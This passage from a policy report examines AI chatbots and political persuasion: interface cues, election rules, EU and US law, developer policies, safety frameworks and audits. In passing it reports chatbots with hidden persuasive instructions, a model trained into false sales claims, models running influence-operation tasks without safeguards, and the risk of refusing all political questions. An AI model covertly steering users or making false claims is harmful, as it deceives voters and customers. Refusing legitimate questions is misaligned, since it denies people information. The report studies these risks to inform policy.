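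The benefit would come from making it easier to compare the reply with the question. Current designs can make this harder. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's chat, the window automatically scrolled the start of each new reply to the top of the screen, which probably pushed the user's message out of view.

They tested a banner that stayed visible throughout the chat, but it displayed the chatbot's goal and appeared together with a card, so the test doesn't show what a fixed question would achieve.

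Highlighting the answer would require a second model to compare the reply with the question. That model would make mistakes, and a wrong "answered" mark could make an evasive reply look better. Keeping the question on screen avoids this and takes almost no effort.

### Showing a model's uncertainty

Gallegos and colleagues suggest that cues about the reliability of AI-written content might help where labels of origin don't. For example, an interface could estimate the model's internal confidence in each claim from repeated answers, as researchers do, and underline the claims that scored low. This is also only a proposal as a defence against persuasion. The experiment by Steyvers and colleagues supports part of it, since readers were better at judging answers when the wording matched the model's internal confidence, but those were exam-style answers, not arguments about policy.

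Such marks would miss some false claims and flag some true ones. Suppose a reply contains 20 claims, 4 of them false, and the interface underlines 3 of the 4 false claims and 4 of the 16 true ones. Most of the underlined claims would be true, and readers might trust the remaining false claim more because it was not underlined.

The marks would be more useful as prompts to check a claim than as verdicts on it. An underlined date could link to a source, and a forecast about rents could show a range and the assumptions behind it. Precise statements of uncertainty did little harm to human advisers' credibility, so developers may lose little by showing such statements.

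Neither kind of display would protect users from a chatbot that selects only true facts that favor one side. The model could be highly confident in all ten facts about tenants who kept their homes, and a row of unmarked claims might make the case for rent caps look stronger than it is. A warning about the chatbot's goal addresses this problem more directly, but someone outside the conversation has to know or suspect that goal.

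## Rules on the speaker and the setting, and which could apply to chatbots

A user who has no reason to suspect a chatbot's goal depends on someone else to reveal it. Some election rules reveal the goals of candidates and advertisers, and others give opponents a chance to answer. Most of these rules rely on a campaign speaking to many people at once, so they may not work in a private chat.

### Four features of an election

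Electoral safeguards rely on a speaker whom voters can identify, words that other people can hear, an opponent who can reply, and a voting date that everyone knows.

A private chat with a chatbot lacks most features of a public political campaign. The user knows which company made the chatbot but may not know whose instructions it is following. Nobody else reads the conversation, and no opponent takes part. The only shared feature is the date of the vote, which is the same for chatbot users as for everyone else.

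| Safeguard | Feature it needs most | Does a private chat have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Sponsor disclosure | Identified speaker | Only if someone discloses who gave the instructions |
| Advertising archive | Words that others can hear | No, unless someone keeps and shares a record |
| Follow-up questions in a debate | Words that others can hear | No, so only the user can press for an answer |
| Equal time | Opponent who can reply | No, though a model can present the other side |
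| Fact-checking | Words that others can hear | No |
| Silence period | Fixed date | Yes |

### Sponsors and archives

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/900* covers political messages in any medium, whether a sponsor pays for them or a party produces them itself. According to the European Commission, it has applied in full since 10 October 2025 and requires advertisements to carry a clear label showing who paid for them and how much. The UK's Elections Act 2022 requires online campaign material to carry a "digital imprint" with the promoter's name and address.

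Disclosure can make a political message less persuasive. In *Sponsorship, Disclosure, and Donors* (2015), Ridout, Franz and Fowler found that American campaign advertisements from an unknown group worked better than advertisements from a candidate, and that naming the group's donors reduced this advantage. In the nearest test with a chatbot, stating the chatbot's goal and instructions halved its persuasive effect.

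A party's own chatbot would probably count as political advertising under the EU regulation, because the party publishes the message. A general-purpose chatbot whose answers happen to favour rent caps probably would not, because it has no political sponsor. If a campaign secretly paid the developer to add an instruction, the regulation would apply in principle, but a regulator would have to discover the payment.

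Advertising archives help with that kind of discovery by letting reporters and rival parties read advertisements aimed at other people, but their coverage depends on how well the system identifies which advertisements belong in them. Le Pochat, Edelson and colleagues (2022), in *An Audit of Facebook's Political Ad Policy Enforcement*, examined 33.8 million advertisements and estimated that Facebook's checks missed 61% more political advertisements than they detected. Google and Meta have since stopped selling political advertising in the EU, citing the new regulation, so the regulation has removed some advertisements that it was meant to make visible.

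An archive of chats would also have to store something different from an advertisement archive, because thousands of people see the same advertisement, while every conversation is unique and may contain private details. The closest equivalent to the advertisement is the campaign's instruction to the model. An archive could store that instruction, the dates it was in use and the number of people who talked to the chatbot, without keeping anyone's messages.

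### Moderators and opponents

When a candidate dodges a question, a debate moderator can repeat it in front of the audience. A chat has no moderator, so the user has to repeat the question.

Evidence on whether debates help voters is mixed. For *Debates* (2020), Bidwell, Casey and Glennerster arranged public screenings of debates between parliamentary candidates in Sierra Leone. The screenings taught voters about politics and changed some votes, and the politicians who took part and won later spent more public money in their constituencies. But in *How Do Campaigns Shape Vote Choice?* (2023), Le Pennec and Pons studied 56 televised debates, mostly in wealthy democracies, and found no effect on how voters made up their minds. Debates may matter most where voters have few other ways to learn about candidates.

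Equal-time rules are meant to stop one side from dominating the airwaves. In the United States, a broadcaster that gives airtime to one candidate must offer the same opportunity to that candidate's rivals, with exceptions for news programmes. In Brazil, free television time in the first round of elections for governor depends on how many seats a candidate's coalition holds in Congress, but the two candidates in a runoff get equal time. *Campaign Advertising and Election Outcomes* (Da Silveira and De Mello, 2011) used this change to estimate how airtime affects votes and found a large effect.

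A developer can train a chatbot to treat both sides alike, even though a chatbot has no airtime to divide. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) describes a test in which a model scores low if, for example, it defends one position at length but the opposing one in a single sentence. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 95% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 96%.

This kind of balance is weaker than equal time, because it holds across users rather than within a conversation. A tenant who asks only for the case for rent caps may never see the case against them, even if the model would have written it equally well for a landlord. An interface could offer a reply from a second model instructed to argue the other side, but users might not read it.

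### Fact-checks and silence periods

Fact-checkers can only correct claims they hear. In *Taking Fact-Checks Literally But Not Seriously?*, Nyhan, Porter and colleagues (2019) tested corrections of claims that Donald Trump made during the 2016 campaign. The corrections made people's beliefs more accurate, even among Trump's supporters, but did not change how people felt about him. Fact-checking therefore seems to affect beliefs more than votes.

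Fact-checkers can't see the claims a chatbot makes in a private chat, and correcting one user's conversation would not reach others who had heard something similar. Fact-checkers could still ask popular chatbots common questions about an election and publish the errors they find. This would catch mistakes that a model makes repeatedly, but would miss a claim that comes up only after ten turns with a particular user.

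Silence periods ban some kinds of campaigning just before a vote. In France, official campaigning ends at midnight on the Friday before a Sunday election. The case for silence periods rests partly on how quickly persuasion fades. In *How Large and Long-Lasting Are the Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads?*, Gerber, Gimpel and colleagues (2011) randomly varied when and how heavily a candidate for governor of Texas advertised in each media market. The advertisements strongly affected voters' preferences, but only briefly. There is little direct evidence that silence periods improve elections.

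A short silence would do less to counter chatbots if their effects fade more slowly. In the American election experiment described earlier, about a third of the effect remained after a month. If the effect faded at a constant rate, it would lose about 3.6% of its remaining strength each day. The effect of a conversation held just before a two-day silence would therefore fade by only about 7% by the time the silence ended. The silence would also prevent new conversations on those days, which is probably its greater benefit.

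Developers could easily switch off campaign chatbots on a set date. Switching off all political answers would be a mistake, since voters may have good questions the day before they vote. Google has already tried a permanent restriction in one product. Bernard (2026), in *How OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms*, found that Google's default search still left out AI-written answers on elections, although its Gemini chatbot had begun to provide them.

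### European law

The EU has the broadest rules on AI and persuasion. The main law is the AI Act, *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024). The EU changed several of the rules' dates in a July 2026 amendment, and the dates below reflect those changes.

| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Ban on harmful manipulation | 2 February 2025 |
| Duty to tell people that they are talking to an AI | 2 August 2026 |
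| Machine-readable marking of AI-written text, for systems already on the market before August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk rules for systems intended to influence votes | 2 December 2027 |

The ban on manipulation has the heaviest penalties, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Guidelines that the European Commission issued in February 2025 set out four conditions, all of which a case must meet:

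- Someone puts the AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
- The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
- These techniques aim to distort people's behaviour, or have that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, so that they make a decision they would not otherwise have made.
- The resulting behaviour causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

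Suppose a campaign runs a chatbot that hides its purpose and gives voters ten true facts in favour of a rent cap. A regulator could argue that hiding the purpose is deceptive. It would be much harder to show that the chatbot appreciably impaired voters' ability to decide and that voting for a rent cap was likely to cause significant harm, as the ban also requires. The Commission says that authorities should interpret the ban narrowly, and Recital 29 of the Act adds that lawful advertising practices are not in themselves harmful manipulation. The ban therefore seems unlikely to cover ordinary political persuasion, even by a very persuasive chatbot.

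The ban is broad in one respect, because it can apply to a system that learned manipulative techniques in training even if nobody intended it to. That could matter for a model like the shop assistant described earlier, whose training taught it to make false claims. It is also easier to argue that a bad purchase is a harm than that a vote is.

The duty to tell people they are talking to an AI covers far more conversations. The European Commission's *Commission publishes guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers* (2026) presents it as a way to reduce "the risk of deception and manipulation". The duty should help people who would otherwise think they were talking to a person. But AI labels did not make messages less persuasive in the experiments described earlier, so requiring campaigns to disclose the chatbot's goal would probably protect voters better.

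The AI Act's high-risk rules come closest to targeting political chatbots. The Act classes a system as high-risk if someone intends it to influence an election or how people vote, but exempts tools that only help a campaign with administration or logistics. Developers of high-risk systems must manage risks, keep technical records and allow for human oversight. These duties were due to apply in August 2026, but the amendment delayed them by 16 months. They will cover a chatbot that a party builds to win votes, but probably not a general assistant that changes votes by accident.

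### Rules in the United States

American rules mostly concern fake media and hidden identities. In February 2024 the Federal Communications Commission ruled that AI voices in automated calls count as artificial voices, so callers generally need the recipient's consent. Later that year the Federal Election Commission declined to write special rules for AI, saying that the existing ban on fraudulently posing as another candidate's campaign applied regardless of the technology used.

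A California law in force since 2019 is more relevant to private chats. It bans using a bot to mislead people about its artificial identity in order to influence their vote. A campaign can comply by saying that the bot is a bot, so this law too requires disclosure of what the speaker is but not of its goal.

Congress has been considering the Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) describes the bill as prohibiting people from knowingly distributing materially deceptive AI content about federal candidates. OpenAI supports the bill, but Bernard notes that it does not seem to place any burden on the companies whose models make the content. The bill also would not affect a chatbot that openly argues for a candidate using selected facts.

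### Developers' election policies

Developers can act faster than legislators, and their rules for 2026 go further than legislation in some respects. OpenAI bans political advertisements on its platform. It also forbids "scaled campaign messaging", which means using its products to make or send mass messages that take sides on a candidate, party or ballot measure. Campaigns may use its tools for internal briefings, translation and everyday writing. A chatbot that texted thousands of voters on a candidate's behalf would apparently break these rules even if it told the truth and identified its sponsor.

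Anthropic's election rules focus on deception. They ban deceptive political campaigns, fake content meant to influence political debate, and misinformation about voting, but Anthropic's tests treat a request to create campaign content as legitimate. An openly labelled campaign chatbot would therefore seem less of a problem under Anthropic's rules than under OpenAI's.

Anthropic has published more about how it tests its rules. It gave its models 300 harmful requests, which they should refuse, and 300 legitimate ones, which they should help with. Opus 4.7 responded appropriately every time, and Sonnet 4.6 did so 99.8% of the time, which is about one mistake in 600.

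The models did less well in longer simulated conversations that imitated influence operations, in which people use fake personas or invented content to manipulate opinion. Sonnet 4.6 responded appropriately 90% of the time and Opus 4.7 94%. If each attempt were independent, someone who tried three times would have a 27% chance (1 − 0.9³) of getting at least one inappropriate response from Sonnet. Anthropic also monitors accounts and gives the models further instructions, so a real operation would face more obstacles than there were in the test.

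Anthropic also tested whether models could plan and run an influence operation without human prompting. With safeguards in place, its latest models refused nearly every task. Without the safeguards, Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 completed more than half of the tasks, though Anthropic says the models would still need substantial human direction.

These tests measure whether a model follows the company's rules, not how much an ordinary conversation sways a voter. OpenAI says it designs ChatGPT not to manipulate users or hide relevant facts to nudge them in a particular direction. That is the right standard for incidental persuasion, but stating it doesn't show how often the model meets it.

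Other companies had promised less by June 2026. Bernard found that Meta did not mention safeguards for its chatbot in its election statement, that Microsoft did not appear to have updated its commitments from the previous cycle, and that xAI had no clear election policy. According to a newspaper report that Bernard cites, xAI's chatbot would readily endorse candidates. Voters who wanted an endorsement, and campaigns that wanted a model that would comply with their requests, could switch products.

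### Persuasion in safety frameworks

Large developers also publish safety frameworks, which describe the dangerous abilities they test for and what they will do if a model has them. In April 2025 OpenAI dropped persuasion from its main framework, the Preparedness Framework. The company argued that persuasion did not meet the framework's definition of severe harm and that many of the problems needed solutions "at a systemic or societal level". In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes this argument and rejects it.

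Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, separately objected that the new version no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models, meaning models that have had further training (Fortune, 2025). Testing only the original model could miss an increase in persuasiveness, because post-training raised models' persuasive effect by as much as half in the experiments described earlier.

OpenAI's documents began to cover manipulation again in 2026, largely because of European rules. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the EU's code of practice for the most capable general-purpose models requires developers to assess four risks in every case, including harmful manipulation. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), published on 28 May to explain how the company meets such requirements, lists manipulation and gives election interference as an example.

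The framework describes three levels of danger for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control over a model, but none for manipulation. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and says that monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand. This argument is reasonable for influence operations, where a company can look for networks of suspicious accounts, but less convincing for persuasive ability, which researchers have repeatedly measured in experiments that a company could run before release.

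Google does set a threshold for harmful manipulation. Google DeepMind (2025), the company's AI laboratory, introduced it in September 2025, and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) still labels it exploratory. A model reaches the threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes settings, in a way that could reasonably be expected to cause additional harm on a severe scale. The framework doesn't define "substantially" in percentage points. A 10-point shift after one conversation might count, but Google would still have to decide whether it was likely to cause severe harm.

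Google DeepMind (2026) randomly assigned people to a model explicitly instructed to steer them, a model without such instructions, or a comparison without AI. The study measured their attitudes before and after, as well as what they did. The model without explicit instructions to steer is useful here because most research on persuasion has left that case out.

Google advises against very costly security for models that reach the threshold, partly because manipulation causes harm slowly and society can defend itself. OpenAI's argument in 2025 also relied on society to deal with persuasion. But fact-checkers, moderators and rival candidates are among society's main defences against misleading political claims, and they can't see what a chatbot tells one voter. Companies that want to rely on social defences will have to tell outsiders more about what their models say.

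### Checks on the model itself

Some measures, such as slowing a chatbot's output to a chosen speed or reading its instructions, have no equivalent in elections.

Regulators could require developers to test a chatbot's accuracy before release. A developer could have the model argue both sides of several hundred policies and publish the share of its claims that were accurate. Software can do much of the checking, since an AI checker with web search rated claims much as professional fact-checkers did in the 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues. It would be important to test the model with instructions to persuade, because those instructions made some models much less accurate. A more accurate chatbot would mislead people less often, but it would not necessarily persuade them less, and it could still leave out the facts on the other side.

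Limits on length and speed would reduce persuasion more directly. Models lost their lead over expert debaters when researchers made the models write short messages and wait before sending them. But those debaters were still very persuasive, so a chatbot under the same limits would be about as persuasive as a championship debater. The limits would also annoy people who want a full answer. A milder version would keep the first reply to a political question short and let the user ask for more. No experiment seems to have tested whether this would still reduce persuasion, and it would do little to protect users who always asked for more.

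Audits of system prompts would address hidden instructions, because an auditor who read the prompt would see the instruction immediately. Detecting it from conversations would take much longer. The assistant that secretly argued about basic income raised the subject in only 3.4% of conversations. If conversations were independent, an auditor would need to read about 87 of them to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once (1 − 0.966⁸⁷ = 0.95). One passing remark would look harmless, so the auditor would need to read many more conversations to notice a pattern, and would have to know which subject to look for.

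European authorities now have some power to do this. Under the July amendment, the European Union's AI Office can order companies within its remit to provide access to their AI systems, explain them and keep relevant documents. It can also appoint independent auditors. Auditors would still have to confirm that the prompt they were shown was the one in use. They would also need to test the model's behaviour, since a developer can train a model to favour one side without writing any instruction. One way is to ask the model the same questions in the voices of many different users and count how often its answers favour each side.

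Researchers could also study real conversations, which would show how often political persuasion happens outside experiments. The EU's Digital Services Act, which gives approved researchers access to some data from the largest online platforms, is a possible model. Chats are more sensitive than public posts because they include people's illnesses, debts and marriages, and removing names may not hide users' identities. A safer system would let researchers submit a question, such as how many conversations about rent caps favoured one side, and receive only totals. Companies already publish some such totals, but they choose the questions themselves.

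Totals would still not show whether anyone changed their mind. To find out, researchers would need volunteers who share their chats and answer surveys over several months.

### Objections and replies

Free expression is a serious concern, because campaigns have a right to persuade and users have a right to ask for arguments. A government that could punish "manipulative" answers might use that power against answers it disliked. In 2024 a federal judge blocked, on free speech grounds, most of a California law against deceptive AI-made election content.

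Disclosure rules are easier to defend because they don't restrict the argument itself. In *Citizens United* (2010), the US Supreme Court freed corporations to spend money on elections but upheld disclosure requirements by eight votes to one. Requiring a campaign to state its chatbot's goal fits that precedent better than limiting what the chatbot may say. Regulators would still need to define "campaign chatbot" narrowly, or the rule could cover a charity whose assistant explains housing law.

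Restrictions could also deprive people of useful information, because long, factual answers help make chatbots both persuasive and helpful. A developer that feared fines might have its model refuse all political questions, leaving voters to look elsewhere, perhaps to worse sources. Bernard notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both count refusals to discuss certain political topics against a model in their tests for bias. This harm would be smaller if limits on length and speed applied only to chatbots that a campaign deploys, while general assistants were subject to audits and accuracy tests.

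Open-weight models are harder to control because anyone can download one and run it on their own computers, where the developer can't see the conversations, enforce an election policy or switch the model off before a vote. As described earlier, a small open model with extra training became about as persuasive as a much larger commercial one. Strict rules for the big companies could therefore push campaigns towards models that nobody monitors. Google's framework also allows weaker safeguards on its own models if similar models are already public with few protections, so one lax developer could lower standards elsewhere.

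One partial solution is to regulate whoever uses the model. A registered party has an address, a bank account and a reputation, and it must follow imprint rules whichever software it uses. Phone companies and messaging services could also require proof of a sponsor before they carry automated political conversations. Neither measure would stop a foreign government or an anonymous group that ran its own model and lied about its identity. It would still have to persuade voters to start talking to its chatbot and keep replying, however.
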